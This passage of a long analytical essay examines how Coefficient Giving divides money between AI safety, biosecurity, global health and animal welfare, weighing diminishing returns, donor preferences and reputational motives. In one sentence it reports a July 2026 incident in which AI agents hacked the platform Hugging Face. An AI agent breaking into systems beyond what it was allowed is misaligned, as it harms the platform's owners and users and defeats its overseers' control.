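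Smith reported in September that Coefficient Giving was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. That figure looks too low, because AI and GiveWell's recommendations together account for about that much, and Berger said in the same interview that the organisation had already given more than twice as much as in 2025. The 2026 row is therefore the sum of the announced amounts and the 2025 amount for everything else, which is assumed to be unchanged.

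The annual reports describe the animal grants but don't give a total. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* calculated that between 2022 and 2024, funding fell by 23% for animal welfare, 13% for long-term risks and 9% for global health. These figures combine Open Philanthropy's grants with those of other funders connected with effective altruism, so they are only a rough guide to its own spending.

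Small labelling decisions change the AI figures. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists a 2025 grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, under "Global Catastrophic Risks" rather than AI. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of who funds the field, counts two of Coefficient Giving's funds together and reports about $400 million for 2025, compared with the organisation's own figure of $351 million. Some AI spending also comes from the health portfolio. ASU's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises a Coefficient Giving programme worth $10 million to $30 million on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries.

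The database is also incomplete. It generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, and those donors gave over $200 million in 2025. A commenter on the historical data thought the database might be missing as much as half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. The 12% figure for 2017 to 2024 is probably too low for similar reasons, since the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for 2024 alone is half of the supposed eight-year total.

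The table also dates the money in two ways. The AI column counts money in the year Coefficient Giving committed it, even if grantees will spend some of it later, as with the three-year, $68 million renewal of support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. For 2025 and 2026, the GiveWell column instead counts money in the year it is meant for.

### Comparison with the 2018 plan

In 2018, Open Philanthropy expected to allocate at least half of its capital to the long-termist bucket. The nearest equivalent today, AI and biosecurity together, got about 30% of the year's giving in 2024 and 42% in 2025, and is forecast to get 44% in 2026.

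However, the expectation was about capital, including money the funder has not yet spent. Karnofsky wrote in his report on 2018 that the organisation was holding money in reserve while it worked out its priorities. It tentatively expected to recommend large sums for long-termist work, which was "less shovel-ready" than near-termist work at the time. The plan therefore implied a low share in the early years. Suppose a funder with $27 billion has given away $7 billion, a quarter of it to catastrophic risks. Those risks would still receive half of the $27 billion if they got 59% of the remaining $20 billion.

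A formal review pushed the share up. Berger (2024) explained in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that staff had spent part of 2022 and 2023 preparing advice for Tuna and Moskovitz on the balance between health and catastrophic risks. They aimed to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if they found good enough grants. Spending on AI and biosecurity then more than doubled between 2024 and 2025 alone.

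### How technical safety grants tripled

Within the AI budget, grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, when the organisation gave over $1 billion in total. The $157 million went to more than 200 grants, so the average grant was under $800,000.

Open Philanthropy attributed the low figure for 2024 mainly to trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with what earlier technical grants had achieved, so the figure partly reflects a judgement about returns. Favaloro, who makes the technical grants, wrote that his team looked for opportunities it was missing and found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

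A year later the same team spent three times as much. In Coefficient Giving's annual letter, Berger attributes the increase to more capable models, which had made it easier to test safety ideas by experiment. The field was now limited mainly by money and talent rather than by a shortage of useful research directions. By then the organisation had concluded that it had been too slow to notice the change and should have expanded earlier.

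If that account is right, a funder can measure diminishing returns correctly and still set the wrong budget a year later, because the technology changes what researchers can do. Spending totals alone can't distinguish this explanation from another, that the team felt pressure to spend and became less selective.

### Karnofsky's estimate ten years later

In 2016, Karnofsky thought that a cause like AI risk could make good use of tens of millions of dollars a year over the following decade. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

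If we take $50 million a year as typical of what he had in mind, then by his rule that ten times the money does about twice the good, a $1 billion budget would do about 2.5 times as much good. Its last dollar would do only an eighth as much good as the last dollar of the smaller budget. This assumes that the supply of good projects hasn't grown since 2016. If it had also grown twentyfold, the last dollar would do as much good as before.

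Twentyfold growth in ten years works out to 35% a year. Berger estimated in 2024 that the set of catastrophic-risk projects good enough to fund had been growing by around 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. His estimate covers only a few years, but it makes it plausible that Karnofsky was right about the shape of the curve but did not foresee how large the field would become.

Spending has recently grown faster than that. The AI budget rises about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while two years of 50% growth make the supply of projects only 2.25 times as large. By Karnofsky's rule, the last dollar of 2026 then does about half as much good as the last dollar of 2024. Berger's staff usually assume that returns are logarithmic, so doubling a field's funding halves the value of another dollar. On that assumption, that figure falls from about half to less than 40%.

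A fall of this size makes little difference to a longtermist who thinks AI work is thousands of times better than malaria nets, but it could change the decision of a near-termist who thinks the two are about equally good. The result depends heavily on the growth rate, which the people who choose the projects estimated.

### What a $160 million grant shows

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far was $160 million to Resolution, which is led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving and plans to use AI systems to speed up theoretical and experimental work on alignment. The grant is slightly larger than all the technical safety grants of 2025 combined, and larger than the amount Karnofsky once thought the whole field could use well in a year.

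According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the $160 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. So even the funder was not sure that Resolution could use the full amount.

An organisation can spend more money without doing proportionately more good. Suppose a group of 20 researchers costs $10 million a year, and a funder gives it another $15 million a year to double salaries and buy much more computing power. The research may improve a great deal if higher pay attracts better researchers or the extra computing makes new experiments possible, but it may hardly improve if the same people run larger versions of the same experiments.

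This matters for AI safety because much of the new money goes to salaries and computing. Resolution pays well above the usual rates for nonprofits and universities, and Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to budget for more computing power and higher pay. Both policies are reasonable when AI companies compete for the same researchers. But if Resolution hires someone from another safety group, the field gains only the difference between what that person achieves in the two jobs.

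Many of the grants are also too recent to judge. Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. The funder took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Faster decisions help if time is short, but they make large totals weaker evidence of how carefully staff compared the grants.

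Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, has a longer record. OpenAI brought it in to help investigate a July 2026 incident in which AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving had given Redwood $36 million the previous November and has since recommended more than $70 million over two years. The investigation is good evidence that earlier grants helped Redwood build something useful, but weaker evidence about what the new money will achieve, because a group's first $36 million can do much more good than its next $70 million.

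### Shortages of founders and grantmakers

Many AI safety projects don't exist until a funder helps create them, so they fit poorly with the usual model of diminishing returns, in which a funder ranks the available projects and funds the best ones first. Berger says in his 2026 letter that many of his organisation's best grants were far above its minimum standard, but that staff first had to recruit a founder or more or less set up the grantee organisation themselves.

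MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, is Berger's main example of early money that made later grants possible. It began as a students' side project, with a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 and five fellows in its first cohort. It now takes around 100 people at a time, admits 4% to 7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. But Berger chose a successful programme, and many small early grants lead nowhere.

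Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to create such organisations deliberately. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the funder offers founders between $200,000 and $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to launch an organisation, and $200 million or more to expand one. It also employs talent scouts and pays a bounty for successful referrals. Its *About Project Tailwind* describes top talent as "the bottleneck to progress".

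A shortage of grantmakers adds to the problem. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this job. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for at least $17 million. Open Philanthropy had a similar difficulty between 2019 and 2022, when its catastrophic-risk grants grew more than sevenfold while the staff who made them only doubled.

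These shortages support diversification better than Karnofsky's smooth curve does. If founders and grantmakers are the scarce resource, moving another $500 million from malaria to AI this year would achieve little, even for someone who thinks AI matters far more. But a longtermist could save the money until the field can use it, as Open Philanthropy did in 2018. To justify spending it on malaria instead, a funder needs another reason, such as believing that the AI field will never be able to use that much money well. People who expect transformative AI within a few years have less time to wait, so the present shortages matter more to them.

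Tailwind also illustrates why nobody can measure the returns directly from the results. Coefficient Giving warns founders that they may spend years working towards an outcome that is "nearly impossible to measure: avoiding a catastrophe". Staff can count papers, trained researchers and safety tests that companies adopt, but they must judge how much each of these lowers the risk.

### New wealth from AI companies

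The value of another dollar from Coefficient Giving depends on what everyone else gives, and other funders are growing quickly. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that AI safety funding from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, will grow from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026. It also projects increases from nothing to $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation and from $30 million to $100 million for the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic. Together with smaller funders, these three gave about $140 million in 2025 and should give about $780 million in 2026. Coefficient Giving's share of the field's funding would then fall from about three quarters to 56%, even though its own budget would more than double. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some grants may be counted twice.

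Far more money may follow. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners spend a tenth of that each year, all causes combined would receive nearly $40 billion annually.

Anthropic went public in November 2026, but it is still unclear how much of the new wealth will go to AI safety. Berger told Smith in September that Coefficient Giving had "basically no idea" what to expect, because Anthropic's donors will each decide for themselves. If 5% of $40 billion a year went to AI safety, that $2 billion would exceed what all the funders in the bulletin expect to give the field in 2026.

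A funder who wants the last dollar in each cause to do equally well should give AI less when other funders give more, if nothing else changes. Suppose the $1.8 billion expected for 2026 is the right amount for the field, meaning that the last dollar just meets Coefficient Giving's standard. For each extra dollar from others, Coefficient Giving should then give a dollar less. But if the supply of good projects grows by half, the right total also grows by half, to $2.7 billion. The table shows how much Coefficient Giving should contribute the following year under these assumptions.

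| Others give | Supply of good projects stays the same | Grows by 50% | Doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8 billion | $1 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $2 billion | Nothing | $0.7 billion | $1.6 billion |
| $4 billion | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The best AI budget could therefore nearly triple or fall to zero without any change in how dangerous the funder thinks AI is. This also weakens the expected-value argument for giving AI nearly everything, because that argument depends on the problem being neglected.

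Open Philanthropy has already used this reasoning in the opposite direction. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks, collapsed in late 2022. Berger wrote that the collapse more than halved the money his organisation expected the field to receive, and so should more than double the value of another dollar. This was one reason Open Philanthropy planned to double its own spending. To be consistent, it should plan to give AI less as Anthropic's shareholders give more.

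The FTX case also shows the risk of relying on money that has not arrived. Open Philanthropy had predicted, "very wrongly, in hindsight" as Berger put it, that FTX's fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars. If it had left AI safety to FTX in 2021, grantees would have lost both funders. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' value. A fall in their share prices could cut the money for safety research while the systems remain just as dangerous. Donors who hold AI shares may also be reluctant to fund work that could lower the value of those shares, so a dollar from them does not always replace a dollar from Coefficient Giving.

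For now, Coefficient Giving treats the expected wealth as a reason to spend more on AI. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it wants them to be large enough to use the new money well when it arrives. EA Funds, which makes smaller grants, cites a similar argument from Ransohoff that the next 12 to 18 months will matter disproportionately. In terms of the table, early grants increase the supply of good projects. This is a good argument for starting new organisations but a weaker one for covering running costs that later donors would gladly pay. It also implies that Coefficient Giving's AI share should fall once the new donors are established. If the share keeps rising, Coefficient Giving will need another justification.

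### Why the record cannot settle the right share

AI's share of spending can change because of decisions unrelated to AI. If Coefficient Giving had kept its original plan of $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, the same AI budget would have been 55% of the total instead of 38%. AI and biosecurity together would have made up 64%, which would have appeared to exceed the 2018 expectation.

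Berger has explained that health spending moves so much because most health grants are about equally cost-effective and lie close to the organisation's minimum standard, so a small change in the standard changes whether many of them qualify. Catastrophic-risk grants vary more, and the best remain worth funding under almost any standard. When the organisation's assets fell by about half in 2022, it raised its standard for health grants, and it later cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations from $350 million a year to $100 million. In 2026, with more money available, it relaxed the standard, and health spending jumped. A funder that becomes richer can therefore give AI a smaller share of its spending without changing its beliefs.

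Donors' restrictions also affect the totals. Open Philanthropy warned in its report on 2024 that its partners' money is not interchangeable, and that the overall distribution no longer reflects what its leaders would recommend if they were free to choose. For example, a donation restricted to reducing lead poisoning lowers AI's share of the total without reducing the amount spent on AI.

A better test would compare grants near the cut-off. Coefficient Giving says it turns down many AI proposals, including good ones. If it published what staff expected from the best proposals they rejected and the weakest they accepted, in both AI and health, outsiders could see whether more money for AI would achieve much by the staff's own estimates. Berger wrote in 2024 that the organisation expected to revisit the division of funding between health and catastrophic risks before the end of 2026. That review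 would be a good time to publish these estimates.

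## Whether the split follows the donors' preferences

That review will end in advice, and Tuna and Moskovitz will decide whether to take it, however good its estimates are. A critic can accept the whole case for diversifying and still doubt that it explains the budget. There are philosophical reasons to fund several worldviews, but depending on which of the rules philosophers defend is applied, AI could get anything from none of the money to nearly all of it. Something else must therefore determine AI's share, and critics charge that it is the two donors' wishes.

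Donors can shape a budget by choosing how fast to spend, how to divide the money between worldviews, and which grants staff may make within each worldview. Critics claim that the division follows the donors' preferences, but most of the evidence of the donors' influence concerns the speed of spending and particular grants, which can change the division only indirectly.

### What the 2018 plan left to the donors

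Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan left the final decision on the buckets to the funders of Good Ventures. Staff might work out the median of their preferred shares, but the plan did not commit the donors to that median or to any formula. Open Philanthropy therefore never claimed that a principle alone would determine the shares.

Argument played little part in setting the reserve for straightforward charity. Karnofsky thought that less than 1% of the capital would clearly be too little, and that more than half would clearly be too much if other grants looked likely to do far more good. Within that fifty-fold range, he chose about 10% because it seemed reasonable. The other board members also wanted the reserve, but generally not for his reason, which was that it would signal good values. Karnofsky expected them to say that without it they would worry more about deceiving themselves. Since they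 agreed on the reserve but generally not on the reason for it, they were probably relying on intuition.

The long-termist share has better support. Karnofsky's arguments for it cannot justify choosing 50% over 70%, but they persuaded him to depart from his own moral intuitions.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a few sub-causes, which together received less than 5% of its yearly giving, and to stop entering new causes by default. Alexander Berger said that Good Ventures made this decision itself and did not defer to Open Philanthropy's view of the costs and benefits.

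Several of the exclusions affected AI or the long-term future. Staff wanted to explore whether digital minds, such as future AI systems, might deserve moral concern, but Good Ventures declined to fund the research. It also told staff that it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. According to Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure runs the discussion site LessWrong, it ruled out funding much of the rationalist community, a network of people interested in reasoning and AI risk. Other exclusions affected wild animals and invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. The farm animal budget did not shrink, because the money was to go to other farm animal work.

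Moskovitz said in public comments that energy, attention and political influence limited him more than money did. He also felt responsible for everything his money funded, even grants that someone else had chosen. People in San Francisco blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney, although his only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later backed the attorney. He thought research on digital minds would encourage people to believe that AI is dangerous only if it becomes conscious, but he did not oppose the research and hoped another donor would fund it. He was not yet convinced that spending on insects would do more good than spending on chickens, cows or pigs. He objected when readers reduced his reasons to a fear of bad publicity.

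His doubt about insects is a judgement about how much good a grant does, but the other reasons depend on who the donor is. They need not be selfish, since a grant that discredits AI safety could do harm. But another donor with the same moral and factual beliefs, a lower profile and more free time could reasonably have decided the opposite, so worldview diversification cannot explain those exclusions.

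*Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises Habryka's view that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. In his account, a grant's risk to Moskovitz's reputation then had to be obviously low, not just low, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy sent a written response but did not take part in a recorded discussion. Habryka also believes that the excluded areas produced many of the field's most important ideas and attracted other large donors to it.

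Habryka has a stake in the dispute, because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding Lightcone's work outside LessWrong. But Berger acknowledged that staff would face more constraints, and Moskovitz said that he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement by default. Both statements support the claim that the donors restricted what staff could fund. The claim about lost ideas is much harder to test. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, replied that his team regularly found other donors for right-of-centre AI policy work and that good proposals in that area were scarcer than money.

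This shows that the donors can stop a worldview's staff from following that worldview's own standard, even though the buckets were meant to let staff follow it. Suppose the staff of the catastrophic risk bucket think a digital minds project is the best use of their next $1 million. If the donors rule it out and the staff fund their second choice, the bucket stays the same size but does less good by its own standard. None of this shows that the donors chose AI's share of the budget.

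By October 2025 Good Ventures had partly changed its position. It was open to funding work on digital minds again, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants and some research on the long-run future, case by case. This could be because the donors' tastes had changed or because staff had persuaded them.

### Grants two to five times as good

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, published on 2 October 2025 under the organisation's old name, reports that when outside donors ask for advice, staff can typically recommend grants they believe are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. A critic might conclude that the preferences of Good Ventures' donors make their last dollar of AI safety funding at most half as effective as it could be.

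The explanation that comes with the figure supports only part of that conclusion. Some excellent grants fall outside Good Ventures' scope, such as those to conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. But policy groups also benefit from donors who share their politics or live in their region, and many grantees want most of their money to come from other sources. Good Ventures could not solve either problem by changing its preferences. Open Philanthropy also expected new funders to notice opportunities it had missed, and pointed to a fund that had backed technical safety research while Open Philanthropy's own staff were slow to expand.

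A grantee's wish to have several donors can produce a large ratio by itself. Suppose a dollar does one unit of good in Good Ventures' marginal grants and two units at a certain group, but the group will take only as much from Good Ventures as it raises elsewhere. An outside donor's dollar then does two units of good directly. It also lets Good Ventures move a dollar from a marginal grant to the group, for a net gain of one more unit. The outside dollar is therefore worth three times a marginal one, even if Good Ventures has no objection to anything the group does.

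A split caused by the donors' preferences can still greatly reduce the good their money does. If Good Ventures turns down $20 million of AI grants that do three times as much good per dollar as its marginal grants, and spends the money on marginal grants instead, it loses as much good as if it had cancelled $40 million of marginal grants.

People still quote the 2-to-5 figure in 2026, but the AI budget has nearly tripled since 2025 and Good Ventures has loosened some of its restrictions. The larger budget would raise the ratio if it reduced the returns on Good Ventures' last dollar, while looser restrictions would lower it. Staff have also had to judge both sides of the comparison themselves.

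### The 2026 decisions

Four recent decisions affected how much money goes to global health, and the donors' own wishes became more prominent in the explanations over time.

| Date | Decision | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 | Good Ventures' assets had grown and it wanted to give faster; closer funding standards |
| July 2026 | An increase to $1 billion | More money expected later; rapid AI progress; more deference to Good Ventures' wish to spend faster |
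| October 2026 | Equity from AI and biosecurity investments goes to the Against Malaria Foundation | Independence of AI policy work |
| November 2026 | Another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028 | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend faster; more money expected later; time for grantees to grow |

According to GiveWell, Coefficient Giving's board approved the original allocation on 8 December 2025. Coefficient Giving said that month that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by roughly 50% since the end of 2023. In July, it listed Good Ventures' wish to spend faster as a third factor, behind expected future funding and AI progress. By November, Reid was attributing the increase primarily to "Dustin and Cari's wish". Reid still gave other supporting reasons, but AI progress was no longer one of them.

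This is the most direct evidence for the charge, but the donors wanted speed. The July explanation for choosing GiveWell has more to do with Coefficient Giving's rule that the last dollar should do equally well in its own health grants and in GiveWell's. After Coefficient Giving relaxed its standard, its weakest acceptable health grant scored about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, while GiveWell was still turning down anything below 6. At the margin, a dollar therefore did about a third more good at GiveWell. GiveWell could also take a large sum without Coefficient Giving hiring many more staff. Both are good reasons to prefer GiveWell to other health grants, but neither involves a comparison of health with AI.

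A preference for speed can still change the division. Malaria programmes can absorb billions of dollars more easily than AI safety can, because AI safety is short of founders and grantmakers. A donor who wants to spend quickly will tend to spend more on health, whatever credence they give each worldview. AI and GiveWell's recommendations were each on course to receive about $1 billion in 2026. The November commitment includes $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core work in 2027, plus $2 billion for malaria over two years. If half the malaria money comes in 2027, AI spending would have to rise about 2.5-fold that year to match.

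Dalva, a reader who thought the July increase was a bad decision, became much less opposed on hearing that it might not come at the expense of other causes. Coefficient Giving was expanding its AI work at the same time, so there was no visible loss that year. There could be one over a longer period, because Tuna and Moskovitz intend to spend down their fortune in their lifetimes, as Open Philanthropy noted in its report on 2024. A dollar that buys nets in 2027 cannot pay for AI research in 2035, so the increase will eventually reduce AI funding unless the fortune grows enough or other donors fill the gap.

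Giving the AI and biosecurity equity to Against Malaria Foundation is a clearer case of moving money between causes. Coefficient Giving announced the gift on 22 October and said it might choose other recipients in the future. The foundation says the gift's value is uncertain and expects no cash from it for some time.

Keeping AI policy work independent is a good reason to give up the shares, and probably to send them outside the AI field, but it does not explain why malaria work should gain money and AI work should lose it. Coefficient Giving could have kept the division unchanged by moving the same amount from its other malaria grants to AI or biosecurity. If the shares were worth $100 million, the charity would still get $100 million, and the catastrophic risk bucket would get back the return on its investment. The policy of giving each worldview its own budget does not justify leaving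 the other grants unchanged, though the donors may have good reasons to prefer that simpler arrangement.

### A comparison with animal welfare

The same question arises within near-termism, where the case for a different split is easier to quantify. In 2023 Ariel Simnegar argued that Open Philanthropy should give most of its near-termist money to animal welfare, because on plausible moral weights the best animal campaigns do far more good per dollar than the best health charities. Open Philanthropy replied that its next animal grant would be only about a fifth as cost-effective as the average campaign studied in a well-known analysis.

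That correction is fair but small compared with the gap. Karnofsky's 2016 figures implied that hen campaigns were 100 to 1,000 times better than malaria nets, even for someone who values people well above hens, and a fifth of that is still 20 to 200 times better. To keep most near-termist money for people, the funder needs much lower moral weights for animals, a strong belief in incommensurability, or a preference for helping people. Advocates of AI funding are in a similar position, except that their multiples depend on forecasts as well as moral weights. Donors who were only following their own tastes seem unlikely to fund AI so generously, but the share for animals seems to fall further short of what the estimates imply.

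### In defence of the donors

The simplest defence is that the money belongs to Tuna and Moskovitz, and they may spend it as they judge best. Habryka, one of their harshest critics, said the same. This rebuts the claim that they owe AI safety a certain sum, but it doesn't address the charge that their preferences explain the split, which could be true even if they have every right to follow those preferences.

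Tuna's history is stronger evidence that the split does not simply follow the donors' preferences. She told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health and development. She was glad that people were working on AI safety but did not fully feel their urgency. She changed her mind because she watched AI progress and trusted the colleagues closest to it. By then, Good Ventures had funded AI safety for years. If the budget had simply followed her feelings, AI safety would probably have received much less during that time.

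The review of 2022 and 2023 supports the same conclusion, since spending on catastrophic risks later grew as staff had planned. It seems that the donors were willing to follow staff advice on the largest question, but that Moskovitz was unwilling to follow it on the 2024 exclusions. Outsiders cannot tell how much staff had adjusted their advice to what they thought the donors would accept.

Coefficient Giving can also reply that someone has to exercise judgement. If worldviews have no common scale, no calculation can produce the right split, and a committee of staff or philosophers would also have to choose a number. This is correct, so critics cannot object to judgement as such. But incommensurability gives the donors a larger role. Without a common scale to show that a split is wrong, almost any split between plausible worldviews is defensible, so the theory does little to restrain whoever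 makes the final decision.

### More than one large funder

Moskovitz argued that his power came from the lack of other donors, not from formal control of Open Philanthropy. He said he would be happy to leave the board, or to enlarge it so that his vote counted for less. If he is right, changing the board would not reduce his power much, because a board cannot spend money that a donor declines to give.

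Jack Lewars, who runs an advisory firm for major donors, would rather have two organisations of Coefficient Giving's present size than one twice as big. Many grantees could not replace its funding if it left, so a single programme officer can decide whether they survive. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. Separate funders could correct each other's blind spots, keep operating if another had a scandal and specialise in different sizes of grant.

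Lewars also gives the case against his proposal. New funders would compete for the same few experienced grantmakers, make worse grants at first and sometimes fund the same project twice. A harmful project is also more likely to get funded when more funders act independently, which is a particular concern in AI safety. Lewars thinks that fewer than fifteen large funders who share information could manage this risk. He acknowledges that he would probably gain business if donors took his advice. But Coefficient Giving, in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), also looks forward to a health field less dependent on any single funder, "including us".

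Funders of that size may soon exist. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. That averages $16 billion each. Their priorities are still uncertain, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring.

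More funders would weaken any one donor's veto, since a second foundation could pay for the digital minds research that the first refused. But they would not make the overall division between causes more principled. If five of seven new donors cared mostly about AI, the world's giving would tilt towards AI because of who had become rich. That tilt would largely remain even if each donor diversified perfectly by their own standards.

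### How to tell a principle from a preference

A principle for splitting the budget can match the donors' preferences for years, until it requires a split they dislike. Suppose Coefficient Giving announced that AI would get 40% of its money while other funders gave the field less than $1 billion a year, and that this share would fall by 5 percentage points for every $500 million above that. If others later gave $2 billion a year, AI's share should fall to 30%. Tuna now feels the urgency of AI herself. If she and Moskovitz had become even more worried in the meantime and the share fell anyway, the split would have followed the rule rather than their preferences.

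The donors would still have chosen the 40%, so the rule cannot remove judgement. But they would have to judge before they knew which cause would gain, similar to the fairness agreements that Open Philanthropy considered in 2018. They might also have good reason to break the rule, for example if AI unexpectedly became much more dangerous. A rule that allowed for such cases in advance would be better evidence that the split didn't just follow the donors' preferences than one they could suspend whenever they felt strongly.

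There is no public example of a rule overruling the donors on the split. Tuna deferred to colleagues when she changed her mind on AI. The equal standards for health grants were a rule, but it applied within one worldview and happened to match the donors' wish to spend faster. Staff and donors openly disagreed about digital minds, and the donors' view prevailed until Good Ventures reconsidered.

A less demanding test would use the method Open Philanthropy proposed in 2018. Staff could record how they would split the budget before the donors stated their own preferences, and repeat this every few years. If the budget moved when the staff's median moved, the staff's reasoning would explain much of the split, even though the donors made the final decision. If the staff's median share for AI rose from 40% to 60% and the budget stayed at 40%, the donors' preferences would be the better explanation.

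## The charge that global health giving lends legitimacy to AI spending

Donors might prefer a particular split between causes because it improves their reputation. Most people admire malaria nets, while work to prevent an AI takeover can look strange or self-interested, so some critics suspect that donors fund the nets to make their AI grants respectable. The charge combines three claims of very different seriousness. The first is that health giving improves the reputation of AI spending without anyone intending it. The second is that the funder kept the health giving partly for this benefit, which would still be compatible with honesty. The third and most serious is that the arrangement deceives the public about what the money is for.

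### A movement with two messages

The most detailed evidence for the charge concerns effective altruism as a whole. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) argues that the movement had two messages from the start. The public and new recruits heard mostly about global poverty, while committed members talked about existential risk, especially from AI. Phrases like "doing good" suited both messages. The public took impartiality to mean caring about people however far away they live, while for the core it mainly meant caring about people however far in the future they live. "Evidence and reason" suggested randomised trials to the public and expected-value calculations to the core. Gleiberman calls this shared vocabulary a "credibility bridge", which led recruits by small steps from an uncontroversial idea to a radical one.

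Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading the movement's online discussions without taking part. She collected over 12,000 public texts and based the study on 4,836 of them, including 1,197 from three forums. The rest included websites, grant announcements, tax forms and recorded talks. She did no interviews, because leading organisations coach members on how to talk to outsiders, and she expected people to be more candid on the forums.

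Some of the statements she found are blunt. In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, whose members pledged a tenth of their income to fighting poverty, wrote that the group that became 80,000 Hours should talk publicly about lives saved and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded an AI safety institute, wrote in 2013 that the movement's other causes mattered to him only to the extent that they brought people to "the actual plot". In 2015 Scott Alexander advised supporters of AI risk charities, himself included, to be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

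These texts are good evidence that influential members thought about which cause to present to newcomers, and that several wanted it to be poverty. The writers were mostly talking to each other, years before the charge became common, so their words are better evidence than a press statement would be. But Gleiberman found the texts by searching and following links, and she gave priority to leaders and core members. She does not report what proportion of them recommended keeping quiet about AI. The texts are also little evidence of how Open Philanthropy set its budgets, since none of these writers was allocating Good Ventures' money at the time.

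Gleiberman also sometimes reads more into a quotation than it supports. Oliver Habryka wrote in 2021 that he did not want the movement to focus entirely on longtermism, mainly because that would break "implicit promises" to the outside world. Gleiberman presents this as a wish to preserve the public's perception of the movement. Habryka may have cared about public perception too, but continuing to fund poverty work because you led people to expect it is roughly the opposite of deceiving them.

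Gleiberman does not doubt that the movement's members, including those who work on AI, sincerely believe they are doing good. But in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt uses Gleiberman's work and many of the same quotations to argue that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and recruits. The quotations do not support a claim that strong, because they show people disagreeing about what to say. The blogger Ozy Brennan told fellow members to name whichever cause they really thought best. Another member suggested leading with something between malaria nets and AI, such as biosecurity. By 2019 a guide for members warned that mentioning only popular causes could mislead newcomers, and recommended mentioning a wide range.

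Émile Torres, a former longtermist, focuses on marketing in *Selling "longtermism"* (2022), which describes how MacAskill chose a definition of longtermism in 2019. MacAskill thought it was probably right that long-run outcomes should concern us most. He chose a weaker definition, on which they are a particular concern, because it appealed to more of the public and to policymakers. The choice matters here because a large malaria budget fits the weaker definition much better than the stronger one. MacAskill gave his reasons on a public forum, but most people who came across the word later would not have read them.

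Torres has weaker evidence for why MacAskill's 2022 book leaves out the vast populations of digital people who might one day exist. Torres suspects MacAskill thought they would put readers off, but MacAskill said he had run out of space. He had already discussed such populations openly in his academic work with Greaves.

Torres and Gleiberman also disagree about the movement's history. Torres thinks it began with a focus on poverty and that many members later turned to the far future. Gleiberman thinks its founders cared about existential risk all along. Toby Ord, for example, was working with Bostrom by 2004 and was a researcher at Bostrom's institute when he thought of Giving What We Can in 2007. Her account fits the Oxford founders fairly well, but Torres's fits Open Philanthropy better. Karnofsky was still sceptical about AI risk when he co-founded GiveWell in 2007, so he could hardly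 have designed it as cover for AI grants.

### What Karnofsky said about reputation

That the health giving came first does not explain why it continued after AI grants began. Open Philanthropy's own essays are better evidence on this than the forums. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that the organisation had sometimes met people who questioned its motives. He thought that working on a range of causes gave journalists a clearer picture of the organisation and that, because press coverage shapes many people's first impressions, this could make a substantial long-term difference to its "brand and credibility". He listed this among the "other benefits", after his main arguments.

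Karnofsky was more direct in 2018, when he defended the reserve for straightforward charity partly as "clear, costly, credible signaling of the right values". In Open Philanthropy's update on cause prioritisation, he imagined a version of himself who had spent less time on subjects such as the risks of advanced AI. He thought that person would instinctively distrust him if none of the money went to straightforward charity. He also expected the reserve to help the organisation connect with the sort of people it hoped to reach.

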